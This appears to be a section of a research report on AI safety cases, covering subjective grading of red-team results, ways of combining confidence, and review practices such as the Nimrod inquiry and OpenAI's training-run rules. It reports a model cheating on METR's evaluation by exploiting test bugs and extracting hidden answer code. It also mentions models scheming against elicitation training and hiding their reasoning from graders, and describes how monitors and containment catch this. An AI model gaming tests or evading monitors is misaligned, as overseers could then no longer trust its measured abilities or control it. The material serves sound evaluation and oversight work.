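The result depends entirely on how the seven disputed replies are counted. If just one of them is harmful, the count becomes five and the upper bound rises to about 1.05 per cent. If all seven are counted as harmful, more attempts would not help, because the observed rate of 1.1 per cent is already over the limit.

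The bounds account for chance variation in which attempts the red team made, but not for errors in the experts' verdicts. If the majority misses one harmful reply in ten, the bound based on majority verdicts also rises to just over 1 per cent.

### When cheating counts as success

A real evaluation in June 2026 depended much more on its scoring rule. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

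Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Someone has to decide how to score such behavior, even if the logs show clearly what the model did.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
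|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, which does not count cheating as success. If cheating does count, Sol is far ahead of Opus 4.6.

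The usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. It is less suitable for an inability argument, where missing an ability is more dangerous than overstating one, and finding a flaw in a test takes skill that a hostile system could use elsewhere. But counting these attempts as successes can overstate the model's ability, since stealing the answer to a week-long task does not prove that it could have done a week's work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

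METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, neither of which depends on how METR scored the cheating. That was a sensible response to a result that changed with the scoring criterion. But using those benchmark scores weakened the evidence in another way, because OpenAI had supplied them. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that drew on its confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

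### Counting every flag

A developer could avoid arguments about criteria by counting a reply as harmful if any grader objects, but this can change the result considerably. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle a person's affairs across several online services, used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 as graders. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 50.0 per cent of the test scenarios if one grader's objection was enough, and in 19.6 per cent if both had to object. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 28.4 and 7.6 per cent.

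If a model passes under this rule, its developer has a strong argument. But each additional grader adds false alarms. Suppose that three experts each wrongly and independently flag 0.5 per cent of harmless replies. About 15 of every 1,000 replies from a perfectly safe model will then receive a flag from at least one expert, so the model will fail a 1 per cent limit. A developer could improve its score by hiring fewer experts, so the reviewer should set the size of the panel.

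Using a single strict grader is riskier. In *X-AgentRed*, Claude Opus 5 was harsher than GPT-5.6 on three of the four models but more lenient on the Claude model. A grader that flags many replies may also flag the wrong ones. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 replies, ten more than the human annotator, yet it missed 35 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful.

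### Comparing with an accepted system

Another remedy is to have the same graders grade the new model and one already in use, without knowing which is which. If the graders are too lenient, they will probably be too lenient with both. The developer can then argue that the new model is no worse, without having to defend an exact rate of harm.

This works only if the graders make similar mistakes on both models. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the human annotator found little difference between the two Meta models, with attack success rates of 4.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama 3. One automated classifier reported 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama 3. The moderation tool reported 3.5 and 7.7 per cent. A developer who graded both models with the same tool could have reached opposite conclusions about which was safer, depending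 on the tool, although the classifier's difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it well. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of safety don't meet at least one of these conditions.

The developer must also decide how much worse a result can be and still count as "no worse". Lee and colleagues tested software for scoring government tenders on 200 synthetic tenders, with an acceptance threshold of 5 per cent. They report that two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time, and a human paired with the software 2.8 per cent. If the threshold applies to the difference between the pairs, as their formula implies, the software would pass even if inconsistency rose from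 3 to 8 per cent, which would make the comparison almost worthless.

### Recording dissent

The developer could also report both readings and attach the disputed replies, with each expert's reasons. This is often less work than it sounds, because graders tend to disagree about a small part of the material. Wan and colleagues' eight evaluators disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 replies, and a reviewer who read only those 112 would have seen 39 of the 48 replies that the human annotator considered harmful.

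In the invented cyber example, each of the seven disputed replies becomes a defeater. Some of the disputes may be about facts. If one expert thinks a piece of attack code works and two think it does not, the developer can run it on a test machine. Other disputes may be about how much vague advice an assistant should give to a stranger, which testing cannot settle.

Recording dissent makes the problem visible but leaves somebody else to solve it. At the same rate of disagreement, 100,000 attempts would produce 700 disputed replies, and an approver who lacks the time to read them will probably accept the majority view.

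### Ethics assurance cases

Ethics assurance cases offer one way to settle disagreements about values. They use the methods of a safety case to argue for properties that no instrument measures, such as fairness. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) gives a template whose top-level claim is that using a system is ethically acceptable. It defines this to mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it.

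The word "reasonably" keeps the definition from giving everyone a veto, because an objection counts only if the person making it is looking for an arrangement that others could accept too. The idea comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, especially from T. M. Scanlon.

As in the BIG argument, the developer compares benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy across the affected groups. It must then ensure that no group bears risk without any benefit, so a city that introduces driverless taxis would have to compensate or retrain drivers who might lose their jobs. The developer also checks that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

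Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss what remains. They use a method called reflective equilibrium, moving back and forth between their intuitions about the case, general principles and practical facts, and adjusting the plan until everyone can endorse it. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and they want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the most powerful participants from dominating.

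Critics call ethical principles for AI meaningless, because terms like "justice" are contested, and toothless, because nobody enforces them. Porter and colleagues respond to the charge of meaninglessness by defining their terms and setting aside a specific part of the argument for trade-offs. Their response to the lack of enforcement is weaker, because it depends on regulators adopting such frameworks.

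The first trial on a real system also shows how hard the method is to carry out. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied the template to Dora, an automated assistant that telephones hospital patients, for example after cataract surgery. Four workshops highlighted an unexpected risk, that Dora might limit the autonomy of frontline clinicians. But the participants were the six researchers themselves, three of whom worked for the company that makes Dora. They planned to involve more of the people affected later, so they had not yet tested the claim that nobody could reasonably object with the people most likely to object.

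For a frontier model, this procedure could help set a rubric before testing begins. People whom an attack might harm could join security experts in deciding whether vague advice counts as harmful, and the safety case would include their reasons. They could not settle whether a piece of code works, and they might never agree on what counts as harmful. If they didn't agree, the developer would have to base its safety argument on the strictest criterion that a participant could reasonably defend.

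### Measuring what people can do

Sometimes a developer can measure an outcome instead of relying on opinion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory rather than asking experts whether a model's biology advice would help them.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) formed the core sequence of work. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

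Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. A safety case based on these forecasts would have badly overestimated how much the models helped novices finish the work.

Too few people finished the trial to rule out that the models helped. The result is consistent with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to an increase of about 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

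Even here, the answer depends on what counts as success. People with AI did no better at completing the core sequence, but a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A developer could therefore report no benefit or a modest one, depending on whether it had chosen completion or progress as its criterion. Hong and colleagues registered completion as their main outcome beforehand, so they could not pick the more convenient result. They did change some smaller criteria. On the second day, for example, they added an easier standard for measuring liquids because few people were meeting the original one.

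The trial's conditions also limit its use in a safety case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks. The models ran without safety classifiers, but they date from mid-2025, and better models and more practised users could achieve more. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Such a trial also takes months, during which a developer may release another model, and it would be unethical to run a trial of a real attack.

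### Whether subjective criteria disqualify a result

The strongest argument for excluding subjectively graded results is that the developer, who has to prove that the system is safe, usually also chooses the rubric, the graders and the voting rule. If rewording the instructions can nearly triple the measured rate of harm, as in Zhang's experiment, the developer has many ways to get a favourable result without lying. Collecting more grades would not correct a biased standard. On this view, the developer cannot shift the burden of proof by presenting a score that has no settled meaning.

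The best argument for allowing subjectively graded results is that excluding them would discard evidence while still leaving developers reliant on judgement. For example, a program that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack is consistent, but it would count a joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, another of Wan and colleagues' examples. Choosing that program is itself a poor judgement about harm. For deception and overstepped authority, there may be no better objective test, in which case a rule against subjective criteria would leave developers with nothing to report on some of the most serious risks.

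Subjective grades can also support a firm conclusion when the difference is large. All eight of Wan and colleagues' evaluators rated one attack method far more effective than the other, although their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Switching among Zhang's 12 prompts often reversed the order of models with similar scores, but DeepSeek V3 consistently ranked as the least safe of the six.

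Given this reply, the objection does not justify a general ban on subjectively graded results, but it is still decisive in close cases. Such a result can support a safety case if the developer establishes the five sub-claims and the model stays within the limit under every criterion that a competent reviewer could defend. In the invented example, a regulator could accept the claim of less than 2 per cent on that basis. To claim less than 1 per cent, the developer would first have to show that none of the seven disputed replies would help an attacker.

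## How much confidence a safety case can give

A regulator that accepts the claim of less than 2 per cent still has to decide how sure it is that the claim is true. The red team may have been weak, or the argument may have an unnoticed gap. Engineers call this degree of belief "confidence". Researchers have proposed ways to calculate it since the 1990s, but many of their colleagues don't think it should be calculated.

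### Risk and confidence

Suppose a safety case claims that a model has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident that this is true. The 95 per cent measures how much the reviewer trusts the argument for that claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the reviewer to someone who hears a forecast of sunshine and knows that the forecaster has been right 19 times out of 20.

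Confidence in this sense covers more than the statistical limit from a run of tests, which allows only for chance.

A decision-maker needs both the risk and the confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them like this, where P is the confidence that the argument is right:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

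If the risk would be 1 in 100 when the argument is wrong, the overall risk in the example is about 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the claimed figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. Lowering the claimed risk to 1 in a million would barely change the total, while raising confidence in the argument to 99 per cent would cut it to about 1 in 9,000.

### Numbers come last in Assurance 2.0

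Assurance 2.0, the stricter version of CAE, is also a procedure for reaching a decision. Reviewers first check for logical soundness, which means that each step, together with its side-claim, implies the claim above it, and that the evidence is strong enough to treat the lowest claims as true. At this stage a claim is either supported or unsupported.

They then search for defeaters. A defeater can contradict a claim, as when a user gets working attack code from a model that supposedly never provides it. It can discredit the evidence, for example by showing that the graders rushed. Or it can show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, perhaps because the red team's requests were nothing like a real attacker's. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim it affects is unsupported, and so is every claim above it, including the top-level claim.

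Barrett and colleagues recommend that the search start with the team that wrote the case, then move to other staff and finally to outsiders. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side. In one of their examples, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it might launch by accident.

A safety case aims for an "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. A safety case for a frontier model can hardly meet this standard for long, because a new jailbreak is the kind of information that would change the decision. At best, a developer can claim indefeasibility for a short period and a fixed set of conditions.

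Some doubts will remain, and someone must assess the risk each one poses. Bloomfield and Rushby say any significant doubt must be treated as a defeater. They allow minor doubts if there are only a few. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but not 100.

This step is difficult for the cyber template, which relies on monitoring to catch novel attacks. If reviewers doubt that the monitoring would work, they must estimate the likelihood and severity of attacks that nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for making these estimates, and suggest that developers put more effort into showing that they could withstand such an attack.

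Only after all this do reviewers estimate probabilities.

### Adding up doubt

Barrett and colleagues expanded a small part of the template's branch on novel attacks to try out the calculation. Their claim is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the company switches the model off within one more day. Each sub-claim needs evidence and a side-claim. A further side-claim is that the stages follow one another without delay, making seven components in all.

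If all seven components hold, the claim is true. Its probability is therefore at least the probability that all seven hold, which, if they are independent, is their product:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

The sum-of-doubts rule is more cautious. The doubt about a component is 1 minus the confidence in it, and the chance that at least one component fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate doubts:

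confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇)

Barrett and colleagues describe this rule as assuming independence, but the inequality holds however the components are related.

They gave the components invented confidences of between 60 and 90 per cent. The product is 17 per cent. The doubts add up to 150 per cent, so the sum-of-doubts rule guarantees nothing. They then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent, with equal confidence p in every component:

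p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

By either rule, the developer needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Product | Sum of doubts (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

A developer that wants 95 per cent confidence in its safety case can allow 5 percentage points of doubt across all the components. If the doubt is divided equally, a case with 50 components needs about 99.9 per cent confidence in each, and the seven-component case here needs about 99.3 per cent. One of the seven components is that executives would obey the rule to switch off a profitable product within a day. No company has a long enough record of such decisions to justify that much confidence.

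These figures can be too pessimistic. If the seven components could fail only together, from a single cause such as an inadequate budget, then 95 per cent confidence in each would be enough. The claim can also be true when a component is false. If detection took two days but the update took only three, the company would still meet its deadline. And because every added component brings some doubt, a thorough case scores worse than one that leaves its assumptions unstated.

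Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both rules, no longer recommend them for general use. They now choose a rule according to how the sub-claims are related. In this example they still favour the product rule, because each stage depends on the one before and confidence in the update already assumes that detection has worked. They get about 22 per cent, but only because they leave out the side-claim about delays.

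The choice of rule for combining confidences can matter more than the confidences themselves. In another of their examples, three sub-claims have confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent. Confidence in the claim they support is at least 55 per cent if the doubts are added and 61 per cent if the confidences are multiplied. It is 85 per cent, the average, if the sub-claims cover separate hazards of equal weight, and 99.7 per cent if each is an independent argument for the same conclusion.

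### Two lines of argument

Independent arguments for the same conclusion raise confidence because all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine engineers who want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes them 95 per cent confident, and an automated analysis of the code makes them 90 per cent confident. Multiplying the remaining doubts of 5 and 10 per cent gives 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent.

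An AI developer might hope for the same result from a red-team exercise and a trial in which novices attempt simulated attacks with the model's help. But suppose that graders use the same rubric for both, and that there is a 3 per cent chance that it misses the kind of help that matters most. That mistake would defeat both arguments at once. The remaining doubts, 2 and 7 percentage points, are still independent, so the total doubt is:

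0.03 + 0.97 × (0.02 / 0.97) × (0.07 / 0.97) ≈ 0.031

Confidence falls to 96.9 per cent, leaving 3.1 per cent doubt, which is six times the developer's estimate. A third study with the same rubric could not reduce that doubt below 3 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for such overlap with a side-claim that the arguments are diverse. With 90 per cent confidence in the side-claim, they multiply 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent and get about 89.5 per cent. This is too low, because testing alone gave 95 per cent, and extra supporting evidence should not make the engineers less confident. Even if the arguments overlapped completely, the engineers would still have the 95 per cent from testing. Allowing for that gives about 99 per cent.

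### A panel of language models

Someone has to supply the probabilities for a safety case's lowest-level claims. Barrett and colleagues did not have time to consult human experts, so they ran a version of the Delphi method with language models instead.

One study assigned 40 roles, such as economist or technology futurist, to 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy read a description of an event and estimated its probability. A program calculated the average and spread of the estimates, then sent all the copies a summary of the answers for another round. It stopped when the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

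Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All the questions dated from after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But calibration alone is a weak test, because if 40 per cent of the events happened, a panel that answered "40 per cent" to every question would be perfectly calibrated without showing which events were more likely.

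The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would hold. It put seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, including the defeaters that cyber risks may outpace monitoring (71 per cent) and that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down (67 per cent). It gave only 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model might scheme to defeat the additional training that testers use to reveal its abilities. Across ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

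If the eight defeaters were independent, these figures would imply about a 0.03 per cent chance that none of them holds. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters before finishing a real case.

Proponents value the method mainly because outsiders can repeat it and examine how it reached its answer, which is harder with a human panel. A regulator could rerun the panel with different wording and see whether the estimate changes. A steady estimate would be evidence that the method is reliable, but not that its answers are correct. Because the 50 copies share the same training, their agreement is more like one expert answering 50 times than 50 experts agreeing. The weighting also favors copies that stick to their opinions, whereas Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have been right.

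The defeaters are also harder to check than the Metaculus questions. One defeater in the published summary is that serious attacks "may stay undisclosed", and no later event could show whether the panel's 69 per cent was too high. Reproducible opinions are easier to test than other opinions, but they are better only if they pass the test, and nobody could run it on these eight. Barrett and colleagues expect that, for now, developers would use human experts, with or without help from models.

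### The dispute over numbers

The best-known criticism of numerical confidence is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined 12 proposed methods. They reproduced the proposers' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense.

Methods for calculating confidence in a safety case have often given implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby recount a case in which confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, while confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. With other methods, 19 strong sub-claims could mask one that was almost certainly false. Averaging could also raise the overall figure when the argument was merely reorganised. Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5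 per cent, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

Graydon and Holloway also found that people who proposed a method usually illustrated it with one plausible example and did not test it by experiment or against past cases. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system, and warned that people could trust nonsense because the computation behind it looks rigorous.

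Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the absurd results come from doing arithmetic on bad arguments. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject an argument with an almost certainly false component before calculating anything. If they did the calculation anyway, the doubtful hazard list would reduce confidence in safety to 0.009 per cent. As for splitting a sub-claim, they say that sub-claims about separate hazards follow natural divisions, and that each fragment of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole.

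This reply deals with the extreme examples better than with milder ones. Suppose that reviewers accept 20 sub-claims about equally important hazards, with 99 per cent confidence in 19 of them and 70 per cent in the other. The average is about 98 per cent, which nearly hides the weak sub-claim, whereas the sum-of-doubts rule guarantees only 51 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the older rules as a way to find weak points. However, they have not supplied the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. They show that their method avoids the known counterexamples, but not that people who use it make better decisions.

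Practitioners also doubt numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a safety case, and Barrett and colleagues report that 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively. The alternative is to work through doubts about the case until none seems significant, then call the confidence "adequate". This approach will probably suit many situations, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

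Verbal estimates can mislead as badly as numerical ones. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American officials understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk although engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold. Bloomfield and Rushby cite both cases and conclude that numbers help only if people have good grounds for them.

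The two sides are closer on what the numbers are for. Bloomfield and Rushby use them to compare arguments and decide where more work would help, and Barrett and colleagues agree that the absolute values deserve little trust. In the seven-day example, refuting the doubt about slow detection would raise confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, while refuting the doubt about executives would raise it only to 20 per cent. The developer can see from this that slow detection is the doubt to address first, even if both figures are somewhat inaccurate. A rule that approves any model scoring above 95 per cent would need much better inputs, and would give the developer a reason to raise each estimate slightly.

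### Where doubt about grading belongs

Subjective grading adds several doubts, which belong in different parts of the calculation. None of them affects the measured claim, because that claim is only about the marks the graders gave.

If the developer can measure an error, such as the share of harmful replies that the graders miss, it should adjust the failure rate it claims for the model to account for that error. It should not also lower its confidence in the claim because of the same error, since that would count the error twice.

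Doubt about whether the rubric captures the harm belongs in a side-claim. If a reviewer is 80 per cent confident in the rubric, this line of argument cannot justify more than 80 per cent confidence in its conclusion, even if everything else about the test is perfect. The rubric alone would then contribute 20 per cent doubt, four times the total that a 95 per cent confidence target allows.

Software engineers face a similar problem with a test oracle, which is whatever is used to judge whether a program's output is correct. In Bloomfield and Rushby's model of an oracle, which uses invented probabilities, a faulty program has a 33 per cent chance of passing its tests. The chance falls to 13 per cent if engineers begin testing only when the specification is clear enough to derive good tests from. The same reasoning suggests that a developer should improve a vague rubric before paying for more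 grading.

When several branches of a safety case rely on the same rubric, treating their doubts about it as independent can make the calculated confidence too low or too high. Suppose seven sub-claims must all be true, and each has a 10 per cent doubt about the same rubric. Multiplying the seven 90 per cent confidences gives 48 per cent, but if the rubric is either right for all seven or wrong for all seven, the correct figure is 90 per cent. When the branches are alternative lines of argument, as in the red-team example, the same mistake makes confidence too high. The developer can avoid both errors by stating the doubt once, above the point where the branches meet.

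Disagreement about values should not be included in the confidence calculation, because it is not uncertainty about a fact. In the case of the seven disputed replies, a reviewer might be 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent by the majority's standard, but only 5 per cent confident that it is by the strictest expert's. The developer should report both figures instead of averaging them, or ask whoever sets the acceptable risk to define "harmful" in the top-level claim before anyone calculates confidence.

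## Review, approval and updating in practice

How much confidence a safety case deserves depends partly on who checks it. Reviewers who share the writers' assumptions will find few defeaters and may approve a document that nobody has read critically. The best-known example is the safety case for a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, which the contractor BAE Systems had prepared in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the aircraft was destroyed because leaking fuel could reach a very hot air duct, a danger the safety case had missed. The flaw had been in the design for decades, and he thought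 the safety case had been the best chance to catch it.

Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork that would confirm this. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and the ministry's project team accepted the task as complete. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the result without checking it properly. None of the three found the flaw, even though the safety case had a writer, a customer and an outside reviewer, much as AI researchers now recommend.

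In a 2011 paper on safety cases, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. She argued that engineers should instead be asked to find out how the system could cause harm.

AI developers have a similar reason for complacency, because their earlier models have not caused a catastrophe. Their reason is weaker than the RAF's, because the RAF had flown the same type of aircraft for 30 years, while a new model may have abilities its predecessor lacked.

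### Decisions made before the tests

Feakins and colleagues call a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". They worry that AI developers could produce such a case by writing it after they finish the model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, for example, designed their framework for a particular "deployment window" and left training decisions as a possible extension.

The York researchers propose that the developer start with a hazard and record what it did about it at each stage. In their example, a model can help someone make a weapon because its training data included relevant science. The developer cannot remove all of that material, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse. Some harmful answers still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before it replies. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept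 the remaining risks, including side effects such as the flattery that training on human feedback can encourage. The developer keeps a hazard log of each hazard and who has to act on it.

A record of the developer's precautions would help with subjective grading. If graders disagree about whether a model's answers are useful to an attacker, the developer's removal of the most dangerous documents from the training data is evidence that does not depend on their opinions. The record would not show how much danger remains, though, and a developer could fill it with precautions that achieve little.

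Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as the "pretraining safety case" that AISI researchers have suggested, because a decision at one stage changes the risks at the next. They reject the idea that evidence about a company's culture matters only for weak models. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has since given such evidence. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he called OpenAI's culture "broken" and wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it moved from launch to launch. This is one former employee's view, but he was responsible for the documents that reviewers read.

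The York criticism is too sweeping about what AI researchers have proposed. Buhl and colleagues apply safety cases to development as well as deployment, and define development to include design, training and fine-tuning. UK AISI defines a safety case as an argument about a "training or deployment context". In one of its examples, engineers consult an evolving safety case while they decide whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing from a bank. The criticism is more accurate about what researchers have written so far, since the cyber template and Google DeepMind's scheming case both consist mostly of tests on a finished model.

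AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in older industries. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the techniques those industries use. They are right, but the justification was never very strong, because Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents in the older industries.

### Greenblatt's objection

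Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that developers should write safety cases. Writing one requires a researcher to argue that the model is safe, and Greenblatt expects this to make the researcher reason worse. He would prefer companies to collect and publish evidence about risk, whichever way it points. He also thinks that if powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies are unlikely to produce a rigorous safety case, or to slow down on their own because they lack one. A safety case written under those conditions would defend a decision the company had already made.

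Joshua Clymer, who helped write the 2024 framework, had the opposite experience: working on safety cases clarified his thinking, because it made him consider faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once millions of people use a model. Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's objection applies to AI safety cases as people now write them. They argue that engineers in their own field use the safety case to gather evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants.

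The Nimrod aircraft had a traditional safety case, and its writers made the mistake that Greenblatt predicts, which weakens the York reply. Clymer's reply is more persuasive, but a researcher who writes a safety case out of curiosity is under less pressure than an employee whose product is waiting for approval. Neither side has measured the effect. A developer could do so by giving two teams the same test results, asking one for a safety case and the other for a neutral risk estimate, and comparing the risk each reports.

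### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave proposed that the Ministry of Defence counter the complacency he had found by renaming its safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, so that their writers and readers would concentrate on what could go wrong. The ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues.

In 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues gave the term "risk case" a different meaning, an argument that the system is dangerous. They recommended that reviewers read one alongside the developer's safety case, and the International AI Safety Report repeated the advice. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, that the authorities rejected them, and that the 2024 paper gives little detail about how they would work.

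The history is a good reason not to rename every safety case. It has little bearing on whether a second team should argue the other side, because the ministry rejected a replacement for the safety case, not an addition to it. The lack of detail is a more serious problem. If reviewers decide for whichever document is stronger, a developer with a poor safety case could win because its opponents could not prove that the model was dangerous, which would reverse the burden of proof. A risk case works better as a source of defeaters, each of which the developer must answer even if the rest of the risk case is wrong. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case used their counter-cases this way.

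### OpenAI's rules for training runs

Under guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, a training team must explain why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before it begins or continues. Another employee then writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. The dissent report is in effect a small risk case, though its author works for the same company as the training team.

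The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Individual vetoes catch more mistakes than a majority vote. If three approvers each had an independent, even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5 per cent of the time, but a majority would notice it only half the time. The benefit shrinks if all three rely on the same briefing or want the same product to succeed. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that it is not confined to one level of management. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident.

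The safety case has to cover training that makes the model less likely to misbehave, containment that limits what it can reach, and monitoring that catches misbehaviour. Staff and AI agents check training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. OpenAI would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels that block further progress. Staff must keep records of what AI agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

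OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including its use as a grader or as a source of training data. A misaligned grader can corrupt the evidence in its successor's safety case, so that safety case needs a record of these uses.

Some of the monitoring was in place before the September guidelines, and Help Net Security described it in August. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity with every token (a small piece of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could continue for about an hour after the first sign of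 trouble. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation it covers. The September guidelines add a stricter rule that stops a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

In thezvi's opinion, carrying out the whole list would be a large improvement but still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. A company that counts only successful escapes will have a clean record for as long as its containment holds, and will learn little about what the model tends to do. OpenAI describes its own list as initial and was still putting it into practice at the time of publication.

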